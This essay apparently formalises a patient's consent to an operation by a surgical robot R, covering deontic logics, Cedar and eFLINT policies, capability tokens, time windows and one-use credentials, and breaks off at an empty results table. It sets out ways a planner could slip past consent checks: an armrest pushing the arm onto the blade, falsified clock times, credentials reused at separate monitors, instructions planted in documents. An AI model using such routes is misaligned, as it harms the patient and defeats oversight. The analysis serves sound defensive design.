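- Dynamic positive permission: (b, ¬y) is in out(G ∪ {(a, ¬x)}) for some (b, y) in P.

Suppose for now that G contains only a duty to use sterile instruments, with no general ban on cutting. P contains Ana's permission, (live, agreedCut), where *live* means that her consent record is in force.

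R may adjust the lamp over the table, because nothing forbids it. This is a negative permission, and nobody granted it.

R also has a static permission to make the agreed cut with sterile instruments, which follows from Ana's permission and the duty in G. The definition adds only one explicit permission at a time, so if Ana had separately permitted cuts along two different lines, R would not have a static permission to make both.

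Dynamic permission limits what rule-makers may forbid. Suppose the hospital wants to ban this cut under all conditions. The ban would also apply while Ana's record is live, so it would remove a permission she has explicitly given. The cut is therefore dynamically permitted under all conditions, including those where no record exists. A programmer who mistook this for permission to act would let R cut Ana without her consent. Even as a limit on rule-makers, dynamic permission suits consent poorly, because Ana must be free to forbid what she permitted earlier. Her withdrawal should end her permission without having to qualify as a new prohibition compatible with the old permission.

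If G again includes the general ban on cutting, adding (live, agreedCut) to find the static permissions puts both "no cut" and "the agreed cut" in the output while the record is live. The original versions of input/output logic close the output under classical logic, so this contradiction makes everything statically permitted, including a cut to Ana's right arm. Every x also passes the test for dynamic permission, because G by itself already forbids the agreed cut.

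Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) avoids the explosion by giving explicit permissions priority over obligations. It then contracts the obligations, which means giving up enough of them to remove the conflict. In Ana's case, the contraction must remove the ban on the agreed cut but keep the ban on cutting her right arm. If one norm forbids all cutting and the contraction can only delete whole norms, both bans disappear.

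### Two inferences that enlarge a permission

Monotonicity is one source of enlargement. Because standard deontic logic defines permission through obligation, RM applies to permission as well:

1. sterileCut → cut (a cut with a sterile blade is a cut)
2. ¬cut → ¬sterileCut (from 1)
3. O¬cut → O¬sterileCut (RM)
4. ¬O¬sterileCut → ¬O¬cut (from 3)
5. P sterileCut → P cut (definition of P)

For weak permission, the conclusion is true and harmless, because if a sterile cut is not forbidden, then cutting as such is not forbidden. But "permitted to cut" looks just like a licence to cut in any way, and software may well treat it as one.

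*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) distinguishes weak from strong permission. A weak permission requires only that some permitted action fits the description, so it also holds for more general descriptions. A strong permission, in Shi's sense, covers every action that fits, so it also holds for more specific descriptions. For example, strong permission to cut includes permission to cut with a dirty blade. Each inference is sound for its own kind of permission. But if a specification uses one operator for both, R can infer permission to cut from permission to cut with a sterile blade, and then infer permission to cut with a dirty one.

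The other source is free choice. Von Wright observed that if you tell someone they may work or relax, you normally mean that they may do whichever they like. As a formula, this is

P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) shows what happens when a logic has both this principle and RM for permission. Let *leftCut* be the agreed cut to Ana's left forearm and *rightCut* a cut to her right arm.

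1. leftCut → (leftCut ∨ rightCut) (propositional logic)
2. P leftCut → P(leftCut ∨ rightCut) (RM)
3. P leftCut → (P leftCut ∧ P rightCut) (free choice)
4. P leftCut → P rightCut (from 3)

The same derivation works for any other action in place of *rightCut*, such as reading Ana's messages. Once anything is permitted, everything is, and no prohibition can hold. A human drafter would never argue this way, but an automated prover applies whatever rules it has, and a planner searching for a proof that its plan is permitted could easily find one this short.

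### Guarding free choice

It would be a pity to give up free choice altogether, since patients do agree to alternatives. Asher and Bonevac (2005), in *Free choice permission is strong permission*, argue that inferences of this kind are defeasible, which means that further information can defeat them. Governatori and Rotolo build a similar idea into the axioms. They use separate operators for weak permission (P_w, still defined as ¬O¬) and strong permission (P_s), and replace free choice with two guarded principles:

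(P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ O¬p) → P_s q

(P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ P_w p ∧ P_w q) → (P_s p ∧ P_s q)

If neither alternative is forbidden, both are available, but if one is forbidden, only the other is. Most of these systems also drop RM for strong permission, so P_s leftCut no longer yields P_s(leftCut ∨ rightCut) and the derivation above stops at its second line. The guard matters when someone has written an "or" into the record. If Ana's form carelessly permits R to cut "the left or right arm" while another rule forbids cutting the right, R gets permission for the left arm only.

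The guard also helps when one choice rules out another. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of dinner guests who may eat or talk but may not talk while eating. Suppose Ana lets R cut along line A or line B, but choosing one makes the other forbidden. Once R cuts along line A, unrestricted free choice would make line B both permitted and forbidden, whereas the guard leaves only line A permitted.

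The guard cannot make up for a missing prohibition. Suppose Ana's form says that R "may cut or not cut". The formula for this is P_s(cut ∨ ¬cut), which permits a tautology. That tautology is logically equivalent to (keepTissue ∨ cut ∨ ¬cut), and these systems let equivalent formulas replace each other. If no rule forbids keeping the tissue, the second guarded principle then yields P_s keepTissue, so Ana is treated as having agreed to it because the drafters forgot to forbid it. Governatori and Rotolo call this a "controlled" explosion, because it can't make a forbidden action permitted, and they suggest an axiom that no tautology is strongly permitted.

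The axiom would not be enough in the two of their six systems that restore monotonicity (RM). In those two, P_s leftCut again yields P_s(leftCut ∨ keepTissue), so if Ana consents to anything, every action that isn't forbidden counts as one she has explicitly permitted. The systems without RM are clearly better for a consent clause.

### A consent rule that outranks the prohibition

Lawyers are used to seeing a general rule alongside an exception. Governatori and colleagues cite Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. They formalise this law in defeasible logic, where a rule's conclusion normally follows but an opposing rule can defeat it. One rule forbids the activity, another permits it for licence holders, and the permission takes priority over the prohibition.

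Ana's case has the same shape. In the rules below, ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission, and r3 > r1 means that r3 outranks r1:

r1: ⇒O ¬leftCut

r2: ⇒O ¬rightCut

r3: live ⇒P leftCut

r3 > r1

Rules r1 and r2 have no conditions, so they always apply. They are separate because this logic builds its rules from simple statements and does not derive that a cut to the left forearm is a kind of cut. Someone has to write out the general prohibition for each action.

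At 10:00 the only given fact is *live*. Proving P leftCut takes three checks:

1. No given fact states that leftCut is forbidden or that it is not permitted. This holds.
2. Some permissive rule for leftCut applies. Rule r3 does, because *live* is a fact.
3. Every applicable rule that forbids leftCut is outranked by an applicable rule in its favour. Only r1 forbids it, and r3 outranks r1.

So R may make the cut, and the logic guarantees that O¬leftCut is not provable. Nothing opposes r2, so cutting the right arm is still forbidden. Before 09:00, *live* is not a fact, so r3 does not apply and r1 forbids the cut. The same is true after the record ends. Nobody has to reinstate the prohibition, because r1 was never removed.

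The ranking r3 > r1 is easy to forget. Without it, neither rule overrides the other, and because the logic is sceptical, it proves neither P leftCut nor O¬leftCut. The cut is then weakly permitted, since it is not forbidden. A verifier that checks only for prohibitions would let R go ahead because the conflict is unresolved. A verifier that requires a proof of P leftCut would stop R, which is a practical reason to insist on strong permission.

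Defeasible logic also has defeaters, rules that can block a conclusion but cannot support one. Suppose a defeater replaces r3:

d: live ⇝ leftCut

While the record is live, d prevents r1 from establishing the prohibition. In the basic system, d does not establish a permission either, so the cut is again only weakly permitted. Governatori and colleagues also describe variants in which a defeater counts as a strong permission. Two verifiers could therefore give different results for whether Ana granted anything in the same line.

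A defeater also cannot suspend Ana's permission, because only an obligation can oppose a permissive rule in this system. A defeater meant to block the cut whenever Ana seems confused would have no effect on r3. Blocking the cut in that case requires a prohibition that r3 does not outrank.

Finding everything that follows from a set of such rules takes time proportional to the size of the set, so a small trusted program could do it. But each run gives the answer for only one set of facts, and to check a plan, the verifier would need the answer for every situation the plan can reach.

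A more recent approach does not use rankings. *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) defines an obligation with exceptions as one that follows from the regulative norms when there is no strong permission to the contrary. Ana's permission then only has to be a strong permission to defeat the prohibition. This is simpler, but every strong permission defeats any prohibition it conflicts with, so a hospital could not add a prohibition that overrides a patient's consent when, for instance, the system's blade is faulty. The hospital would have to write that condition into the permission itself.

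### Exceptions in default logic

Default logic, another way to handle exceptions, attaches an "unless" clause to each rule. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give the example of a religious norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. Each line of a derivation carries two sets of statements. The premises must prove everything in one set and nothing in the other. For Ana's cut, the premises would have to prove *granted* but neither *withdrawn* nor *from1100*. A checker can test each line against its own sets, which makes derivations easy to audit.

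Piazza and Sabatini's method of drawing conclusions is less suited to safety. They use credulous reasoning, which accepts a conclusion if at least one consistent way of applying the norms supports it. They argue that a sceptical approach would rule out viable obligations too early. But for permissions to cut people, wrongly accepting a permission is worse than wrongly rejecting one. If the norms conflict, a sceptical verifier may delay an operation that Ana wanted, while a credulous one may let R cut because one reading of the norms permits it.

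Credulous conclusions are also hard to remove. Piazza and Sabatini show that adding norms never removes one, because some consistent way of applying the enlarged set still contains it. If a hospital noticed a missing safeguard and added the norm "do not cut after a withdrawal", the permission would remain. Adding the fact *withdrawn* would end it if the original rule had an "unless withdrawn" clause. A missing fact is also dangerous, because the clause permits the cut until someone tells the system that Ana has withdrawn.

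### Permission to ensure or to admit an outcome

The logics so far treat R's cut as something that R either makes or doesn't make. In practice Ana may flinch, and then the result depends on both of them. Shi distinguishes an action that ensures an outcome, whatever else happens, from one that admits it, or leaves it possible. In Shi's example, a new factory shares a river with an older one that may dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams. The new factory ensures that the fish survive if it dumps 20 grams, but only admits their survival if it dumps 60, because the outcome then depends on how much the older factory dumps.

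Suppose Ana permits any cut "as long as the blade stays inside the marked area". R could hold her arm in a rest, so that the blade stays inside even if she flinches. It could also cut with her arm free, in which case the blade stays inside only if she keeps still. A permission to admit the outcome covers both methods, while a permission to ensure it covers only the first, which is surely what Ana meant. Shi proves that neither kind of permission can be defined in terms of the other, so a specification language with only one of them can't express the difference.

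Permission to ensure an outcome is still too broad if the record names only the outcome. In Shi's strong sense, it makes every action that ensures the outcome permissible, so permission to ensure the removal of Ana's tumour would also permit amputating her arm. Ana's record avoids this because it names the action as well as the goal.

Shi's weak permission to ensure holds if at least one permitted action guarantees the outcome, so checking it can reveal an exception that is too narrow to be useful. If Ana has consented but no permitted action could remove the tumour, someone has probably made a drafting error. Shi gives an algorithm that checks such formulas in time proportional to the formula's length times the model's size.

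### Three encodings for a verifier

A verifier could use a permission operator, ranked rules or a conditional that contains no notion of permission at all. Let cross(R, Ana, a, τ, t) mean that R crosses Ana's boundary by action a at moment t of trace τ, and let covers(ρ, a, τ, t) mean that this action falls within the scope of record ρ. The conditional is then

∀τ ∈ Tr(π), ∀t, ∀a: cross(R, Ana, a, τ, t) → ∃ρ: active(ρ, τ, t) ∧ covers(ρ, a, τ, t)

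Under the formula, a crossing occurs only while an active record covers it. The same record must both be active and cover the action. If the formula let one record be active and another cover the action, an active record for the left forearm and last year's expired record for the right would together let R cut the right arm today.

The conditional has a precedent in deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1988 system by Meyer that treats an action as forbidden if carrying it out necessarily leads to a violation. Meyer's system evaluates only the state in which the action ends, while later logics also evaluate the intermediate states. Ana's rule needs one of these later logics, because an unauthorised cut is still a violation after R has closed it neatly.

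A permission operator is the most expressive of the three encodings. It can represent that Ana permits one of two cuts, or that the permission to cut carries a duty to close the wound, and a prover can derive what follows. But each axiom for the operator is another way a permission can extend beyond what Ana granted. The standard operator is unusable because it contradicts the prohibition. A strong operator without RM is much better, but people would have to check its axioms as carefully as they check Ana's record.

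Ranked rules are closer to how laws and hospital policies are written, and they keep the prohibition separate from its exceptions, so different people can maintain them. Readers can also trace a verdict to the rules behind it, such as that R may cut because r3 applies and outranks r1. But adding a rule can change a conclusion, since a new high-ranking permission can widen what R may do even if no existing rule changes. A proof about a plan therefore holds only for the exact set of rules the verifier used.

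With the conditional, the verifier needs only ordinary logic and can check each trace separately. The prohibition and the consent can't contradict each other, because they are parts of one statement. RM for permission and free choice don't apply, because the conditional contains no permission operator. The default also protects Ana, since a crossing that no record covers is a violation even if nobody thought to forbid it. The previous section's requirement that every active record originate in an act by Ana takes the place of strong permission.

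The conditional does not represent duties, conflicts or reasons. It does not require R to close the wound, so that needs a separate rule. When it rejects a cut, it does not show whether Ana never agreed, withdrew her consent or agreed to something else. It also depends heavily on how two predicates are defined. If *cross* misses some way of entering Ana's boundary, the conditional allows that entry without any record. If *covers* is too broad, a plan can pass the proof even though it includes acts Ana did not agree to.

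The conditional seems the best form for the rule that the verifier checks, while ranked rules may be better for people to write. A program could translate one into the other once the ranking is fixed. Suppose the hospital later decides that R may cut wherever necessary to stop life-threatening bleeding. With ranked rules, someone adds one line, and a reader has to work out which prohibitions it defeats. With the conditional, someone adds "or there is life-threatening bleeding" to the right-hand side of the formula, and anyone comparing the old and new versions can see that R no longer needs a record from Ana in that case.

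## Limiting a permission by action, purpose, time and number of uses

Under the conditional rule, R may cross Ana's boundary only while an active record covers what R does, so the rule depends on what "covers" means. Ana agreed to one operation on one forearm, for one purpose, within two hours. Each of these limits needs a form that a program can check. The place and the time are fairly easy. The limit to one operation is harder to check than it looks, and no program can check purpose directly.

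### Scope as a set of requests

Access-control languages, which organisations use to decide who may open which file, offer a ready-made definition of scope. They describe an attempted action as a request with four parts:

q = (p, a, o, c)

Here p is the principal (whoever is acting), a is the action, o is the object it affects and c is the context, such as the time. The scope of a permission P is the set of requests it allows:

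sem(P) = {q : P allows q}

*AutoCedar* (2026), which deals with access policies written by AI, defines the meaning of a policy P, written sem(P), as the set of requests it allows. Two policies that allow the same requests are therefore equivalent, even if their text differs. P₁ is narrower than P₂ if sem(P₁) is a proper subset of sem(P₂), and a solver can check this automatically for many policies.

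Permission to cut Ana's left forearm with a sterile blade is narrower than permission to cut her left forearm. But in many pairs of permissions, neither is narrower than the other. Suppose one version of Ana's record allows cuts anywhere on the forearm until 10:00, and another allows cuts only along a marked line until 11:00. Each version allows cuts that the other forbids. Replacing the first version with the second would newly allow R to cut at 10:30, though a hospital might think it had tightened the rules because the line is much smaller than the forearm.

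The definition also depends on which details a request includes. If requests have no field for depth, no policy can limit depth, so a request to cut into the tendon gets the same answer as a request for a shallow cut.

### Ana's consent as a Cedar policy

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe along with proofs about its design. AWS also uses it to control which tools AI agents may call, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. A Cedar policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a head that specifies the principal, action and resource, and optional conditions. (Cedar's own name for the head is "scope", a narrower use of the word than the one here.)

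Suppose Ana's operation takes place in London on 14 June 2027. Her consent could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == System::"R-build-4172",
  action == Action::"cutSkin",
  resource == BodySite::"7f3c-left-forearm"
)
when {
  context.now >= datetime("2027-06-14T09:00:00+0100") &&
  context.now <  datetime("2027-06-14T11:00:00+0100") &&
  context.operationsCompleted == 0 &&
  context has withdrawn && !context.withdrawn
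};
```

Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy matches it. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit policy matches, and denies it if none does.

With only Ana's policy in force, R may cut her left forearm at 10:00. It may not cut her right arm or read her messages, even though no rule forbids either, because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. This default already enforces the plain rule against crossing boundaries. Writing that rule as a forbid policy as well would be a mistake, because a forbid overrides every permit and no consent could lift it. Forbid policies are better for limits that should hold whatever Ana agrees to, such as a ban on cutting with a faulty blade.

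Cedar skips any policy it cannot evaluate, which can allow an action after consent has been withdrawn. Suppose the hospital handles withdrawal with a separate policy that forbids cutting when context.withdrawn is true, and the software that assembles the request leaves this field out. Cedar then ignores the ban, and a permit policy with no withdrawal condition still lets R cut. If the condition is inside the permit policy, the same omission leads Cedar to refuse the request. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request after an error, but then one faulty policy added to a hundred good ones could stop a working application. They instead left each application to read the error report and decide how to respond. For R, any error should rule out further cutting.

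The wording of the condition matters too. Cedar has a validator that makes authors check that an optional field exists before they use it. An author could satisfy the validator with

unless { context has withdrawn && context.withdrawn }

but if the field is missing, this condition is false and R may cut. The version in Ana's policy requires the field to be present and false.

Two smaller mistakes would also widen the permission. Cedar's documentation warns against ever reusing identifiers, because old policies then apply to the new holder. If the resource were "bed4-left-forearm", Ana's consent would apply to the next patient in bed 4. If the author wrote "Z" (for UTC) instead of "+0100", R could cut between 10:00 and 12:00 London time.

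### Duties in eFLINT and ODRL

Cedar decides one request at a time and cannot express duties, so nothing in Ana's policy requires R to close the wound. eFLINT, a language from the University of Amsterdam, has duties built in. Its duties and powers correspond broadly to Hohfeld's, and each duty has a holder and a claimant (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025, *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*). *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) gives a simple example in which a person can ask a sibling for help, and asking creates a duty for the sibling to help. The language's first case study, in *eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues, 2020), formalised the clause of the EU's data protection law that makes consent a ground for processing personal data.

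R's cut and the duty that follows from it could look like this:

```
Act cut-forearm Actor system Related to patient
  Holds when consent(patient, system)
  Conditioned by window-open()
  Creates duty-to-close()

Duty duty-to-close Holder system Claimant patient
  Violated when closing-overdue()
```

In eFLINT, a forbidden act counts as a violation but still takes effect. If R cuts at 11:05, the program records the violation and also creates the duty to close the wound. This is right for surgery, because an unauthorised wound needs closing too. Van Binsbergen and colleagues chose this design because they think no system can prevent every violation in advance, partly since people interpret norms differently.

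The same feature is dangerous for the act of giving consent. Suppose the specification allows this act only after a clinician's attestation, and some program performs it in Ana's name without one. eFLINT records a violation and creates the consent anyway, so R's later cuts count as permitted. The remedy is to attach the condition to the effect:

Creates consent(patient, system) When attested(patient)

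The premature act now has no effect, because the program lacks the power to create Ana's consent. A prohibition alone would have left the program with that power. eFLINT's semantics don't include clocks yet, so an outside component has to open and close the time window.

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) is a web standard for stating what people may do with digital content. An ODRL permission applies only if all its constraints hold and all its duties have been fulfilled. A constraint compares two values, such as the date and a deadline. A refinement narrows the action itself, for example by limiting printing to 1,200 dots per inch or less. Ana's permission could have a refinement that limits depth.

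ODRL's duties suit Ana's case less well. A duty attached to a permission is a precondition, like payment before viewing a film. That fits the clinician's attestation, but R cannot close the wound before it has permission to open it, so the closing duty needs its own rule. ODRL can also limit the number of uses by comparing a running status with a limit, but the author has to know whether the status includes the current use. If it counts only earlier uses, "at most 1" lets R operate twice, because the status is still 1 when R begins the second operation. If it includes the current use, "fewer than 1" never lets R operate.

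ODRL also arranges actions in a hierarchy, and permission for a broad action covers every action filed under it. If someone files "amputate" under "operate", permission to operate on Ana's arm includes permission to amputate it.

For R, Cedar's default and simple ranking seem best for deciding whether a cut may go ahead, and something like eFLINT's duties could track what R owes Ana afterwards.

### What R can bring about through others

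The policies so far list what R may do itself. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do directly to objects it can access, while authority also includes effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without permission.

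R could gain authority over Ana's body in the same way. Suppose R may send commands to a motorised armrest. R could hold its blade still just outside the marked area while the armrest slides Ana's arm against the blade. If the policy restricts only the blade's movements, R has permission for every command it gives. Similarly, R might have no access to Ana's messages but be able to question a ward assistant program that has access. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) lists this kind of combination among the attacks on AI agents. For example, a tool that reads files and another that sends email can together leak a private document, even though neither is malicious.

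To find out what R might bring about, one can draw an arrow from each program to everything it may use. If no path leads from R to Ana's messages, R cannot get them through the system's ordinary channels, whatever its planner comes up with. If there is a path, R might be able to get them, depending on how the programs along it behave. The ward assistant might refuse all questions about messages, but someone would have to prove that it always does. With an untrusted planner, removing the path is usually safer.

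So the specification should treat crossings by devices under R's control as R's own. Let D(R) contain R and every device that acts on its commands. The conditional rule becomes

∀τ ∈ Tr(π), ∀t, ∀a, ∀d ∈ D(R): cross(d, Ana, a, τ, t) → ∃ρ: active(ρ, τ, t) ∧ covers(ρ, d, a, τ, t)

Ana's record covers cuts by R to her left forearm but not an armrest pushing her arm onto a blade, so the verifier rejects a plan in which that happens.

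This rule is hard to apply to people. If D(R) included the nurse, and the world model let the nurse do anything after hearing from R, every plan in which R speaks to the nurse would fail. If D(R) leaves the nurse out, R might persuade her to do something R is not permitted to do. Restricting R to approved messages, as with Ana, reduces this danger but again prevents some useful conversation.

Miller and Shapiro trace much excess authority to passing programs the names of files instead of access to them. When a Unix user types "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the copying program receives two names, and to open those files it must be able to open any file the user can. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files and gives the program access to just those two, which is all it needs. This kind of access is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object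 and lets its holder act on it.

A hospital could likewise give R the name "Ana, left forearm" and a blade that can cut anyone anywhere, or it could give R a reference to a trusted controller that moves the blade only within the marked area. With the controller, R has no way to express a request to cut the right arm. The controller has to be correct and have the arm's location.

### Passing the permission on

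Suppose R wants a second device, V, to seal small blood vessels during the operation. R should pass on a narrower form of its permission that covers only what V needs. Narrowing a permission in this way is called attenuation.

Macaroons, a kind of digital token dating from 2014, make attenuation easy. The issuer has a secret key K and a keyed hash function H, whose output nobody can feasibly reverse or compute without the key. The issuer starts with an identifier and computes s₀. Each new restriction, called a caveat, then produces a new value:

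s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, "left forearm only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "before 10:20")

The token contains the identifier, the list of caveats and the latest value. If R holds the token with s₁, it can add the time limit itself, without contacting the issuer, and give V the version with s₂. V cannot remove the time limit, because that would take s₁, which V cannot work out from s₂. When V presents the token, the issuer recomputes the chain from K and checks that every caveat holds. Because all the caveats have to hold, each new one can only shrink the scope:

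sem(P with caveat k) = sem(P) ∩ {q : q satisfies k} ⊆ sem(P)

R still has its own, broader token, and anyone who copies V's token can use it unless a caveat ties it to V.

The cryptography also does not address a problem with consent. Ana gave permission to R, and a request includes its principal, so by the definition of scope above, any action by V is outside that permission, however small. Apeiron and colleagues also hold that a change of receiver creates a new consent. Ana's record should therefore state whether R may pass anything on, and to which device. If the record does not specify this, R should not be allowed to pass anything on.

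Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use a rule of this kind for AI agents that call software tools. When one agent passes a token to another, the new token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When an agent passes on a token, the action a and resource r stay the same. The call budget b must not increase, the expiry time e must not get later, and the number of further hand-offs d must fall. A separate rule specifies which types of agent may pass tokens to which. Ana's record could allow one hand-off, only to V, for sealing vessels.

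The inequality for budgets does not by itself limit a permission to one use. If R has a token for one call and gives another device a token for one call, both tokens satisfy the inequality, but the two devices could make two calls in total. Preventing this requires either a shared counter or a rule that subtracts from R's budget any calls it passes on.

### The time window

Cedar compares the time of one request with the limits in a policy. The verifier needs statements about whole traces, and temporal logic provides them. Three operators are enough here:

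- □φ: φ holds at every moment ("always").
- φ S ψ: ψ held at some moment up to now, and φ has held ever since.
- ◇≤d φ: φ holds at some moment within the next d.

Ana's window is then

□(cut → (from0900 ∧ ¬from1100))

and the requirement that her consent still stands is

□(cut → (¬withdrawn S granted))

If Ana grants consent at 08:50 and withdraws it at 09:31, the part in brackets after the arrow is true at 09:30 and false at 09:32. It becomes true again only if she grants consent again. "Since" works better than "Ana has granted consent at some time", which would still be true after she withdrew, or "Ana has never withdrawn", which would stay false even if she granted consent again.

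A bound on "since" limits how old a consent can be. With S≤120min, Ana's consent would lapse at 10:50, two hours after she gave it, although her window runs until 11:00. This limit is separate from the window, and a hospital may want both.

Some authorisation logics instead attach an interval of time to each statement, so that Ana's permission holds @ [09:00, 11:00]. A conclusion holds only while all its premises do. If the clinician's attestation of her competence holds @ [08:50, 10:00], the combined permission holds only for the overlap:

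[09:00, 11:00] ∩ [08:50, 10:00] = [09:00, 10:00]

R may not cut at 10:15, although Ana's own consent is still in date, unless the clinician renews the attestation.

#### Why cutting must stop at 10:54

The window formula lets R cut at 10:59. If R must also close the wound by 11:00, that is too late, because closing takes up to 6 minutes. Suppose R makes its last cut at time t and starts closing at once. In the worst case it finishes at t + 6 minutes, so

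t + 6 min ≤ 11:00, which gives t ≤ 10:54

Cedar can express this limit directly. Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024) defines a function that shifts a time by a given duration, and the condition becomes

context.now.offset(duration("6m")) <= datetime("2027-06-14T11:00:00+0100")

This is better than writing 10:54 into the policy because a reader can see where the limit comes from and change the 6 minutes if closing turns out to take longer.

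The time t must be the end of the last cut. If one stroke of the blade can take 10 seconds, R must start the last one by 10:53:50. The first cut needs its own limit, because under the rule so far R could open Ana's arm at 10:53, find that there is no time to remove the tumour, and have to close the wound again. If the removal can take m minutes, R must make its first cut at least m + 6 minutes before 11:00.

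Closing the wound also puts a needle through Ana's skin, so it is a crossing and needs permission. That permission should not end at 11:00, because if a suture breaks and closing takes 7 minutes, an absolute time limit would require R to leave the wound open.

#### Clocks and events

Cedar has no clock, so the application supplies the current time with each request. One reason Cedar has no built-in function for the current time is that such a function could return two different values within a single policy, and the solver could not model it. For R, this means a trusted component must supply the time. If the planner filled in the request, it could give the time as 10:00 all day.

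The verifier also has to assume a limit on the clock's error. If the reading is always within ε of the true time, R may cut only while

09:00 + ε ≤ reading ≤ 10:54 − ε

With an error of up to 1 second, this is from 09:00:01 to 10:53:59. A short delay between the check and the cut moves the end earlier still. If a correction moved the clock from 10:55 back to 10:53, the closed window would reopen and R would regain its permission, so the monitor should record that the window has closed and ignore later clock readings.

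A permission can also expire when an event occurs, such as the removal of the tumour, a withdrawal or the end of Ana's competence. Events track the progress of the case more closely than a fixed time does. If R removes the tumour at 09:40, it should not be free to keep cutting until 11:00. But event-based expiry fails if the message reporting the event never arrives, while a time limit needs no such message. A record should therefore include both, and the permission should end at whichever comes first.

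Short-lived tokens combine the two. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds. If R needed a new token every 30 seconds to keep cutting, it would use 228 between 09:00 and 10:54. If R lost contact with the component that issues the tokens, its permission to cut would lapse within 30 seconds.

### Once

In ordinary logic, a premise can be used any number of times. If *yes* stands for Ana's signed consent, and op₁ and op₂ stand for two operations that each fit its terms, then *yes*, *yes* → op₁ and *yes* → op₂ together imply that R may perform both. The logic has no way to treat the consent as used up after op₁.

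Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats premises as resources. The formula yes ⊸ op₁ means that using up *yes* yields op₁. Given yes ⊸ op₁ and yes ⊸ op₂, R can derive either op₁ or op₂ from one *yes*, but needs two to derive both. Researchers in access control call a signed statement that a proof uses up in this way a consumable credential.

Linear logic is too strict for Ana's permission, because it requires a proof to use every premise exactly once. If R examined the arm and decided against surgery, Ana's permission would go unused and the proof would fail. R is free not to operate, so the permission should follow affine logic, a variant that lets a proof discard a premise but not use it twice. Linear logic is right for the wound, however. If the first cut produces a resource *openWound* that only closing can use up, no proof can reach the end of the operation with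 the wound still open.

What counts as one use? Removing a tumour takes many strokes of the blade, so a budget of one stroke would be useless. The Cedar policy above counts completed operations, and this has the opposite fault, because R could open a second wound on the forearm before closing the first. A better rule makes R spend Ana's consent when it begins:

yes ⊸ operationOpen

R may then make cuts only during that one operation. The operation ends when the wound is closed, and R has no *yes* left to start another.

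The logic governs only what R can derive within one proof, so R could present the same credential to two monitors that cannot communicate, and both would accept it. To prevent this, someone has to keep a single trusted record of spent credentials, and mark Ana's consent as spent there before the first cut. If the consent were marked afterwards and the system crashed in between, R could restart and operate again. If it is marked first, a crash may waste her consent, and she would have to sign again.

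*CAPSTONE* (Yu, Watt and colleagues, 2023) applies a form of linearity to hardware capabilities, which control access to regions of memory. No program can duplicate a linear capability, so whoever passes one on no longer has it. This would prevent R and V from both holding the same permission. But the holder can use a linear capability for any number of reads and writes, so enforcing Ana's "once" also requires a counter.

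The budget in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking policy is such a counter, and it allows one call per token for sending money. But their system, AgentCap, issues a new token for each request that passes its checks, and none of its seven conditions for issuing one limits how many an agent may obtain. The budget therefore stops an agent from reusing a token, but not from making a second payment with a new one. For R, the count has to belong to Ana's consent record, so that a new token cannot restore uses the operation has already used up.

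### Purpose

Limits on time and number of uses don't stop R from performing a wrong action once within the allowed time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with a version that limited only the lifetime and number of calls. The full system completed the intended task and blocked all three malicious calls, while the reduced version let through eight calls before its budget ran out.

The Cedar policy has the same weakness. It does not mention the tumour, so R could use the permission to remove a harmless second lump from the same forearm. An author can fix this by naming a smaller site, but that does not limit R's purpose. Suppose a laboratory wants fresh tissue from tumours like Ana's. At 09:30 R makes a cut along the agreed line, removes the tumour and sends it to the usual pathologist, who shares samples with the laboratory. R might do all this to treat Ana or to supply the laboratory.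 The trace is the same either way, and the specification tests only traces, so it cannot distinguish the two purposes.

A plan contains more evidence than a single trace because it also determines what R would do in situations that may not arise. If a final scan showed that the tumour had gone, a plan meant to treat Ana would stop, while a plan meant to collect tissue might continue. The specification can include a rule such as "if the final scan shows no tumour, do not cut". Each such rule captures part of the purpose, but someone has to think of the situation beforehand.

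Otherwise, designers check things that usually go along with a purpose, such as a permitted workflow. In the banking policy, an agent must hold a valid token for checking the balance before it can send money. R might similarly have to scan the arm, mark the site and get the clinician's confirmation before cutting. This blocks stray cuts, but it also blocks sensible departures from the usual order, and R could still follow every step for the laboratory's benefit.

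A stated commitment is weaker evidence, but it lets people hold R to it. An agent using AgentCap declares an intent from an approved list, such as paying a bill, and its token is valid only for that intent. This stops the agent from obtaining a token for one declared purpose and using it for another, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat the declaration as proof of good behaviour, because the model supplies it. R's commitment to remove the tumour is a little more useful, because anyone can check afterwards whether R removed it.

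Labels on data are a third substitute. AgentCap labels sources as trusted or untrusted, and rejects a payment if the recipient's name comes only from an untrusted source, such as a document planted by an attacker. R's monitor could require the coordinates of each cut to come from the plan the clinician approved. Images of Ana's arm could carry the label "treatment only", though this protects her only if every program that receives them follows the label.

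Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The percentages show how often the attacks succeeded:

| Benchmark (attacked cases) | Model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
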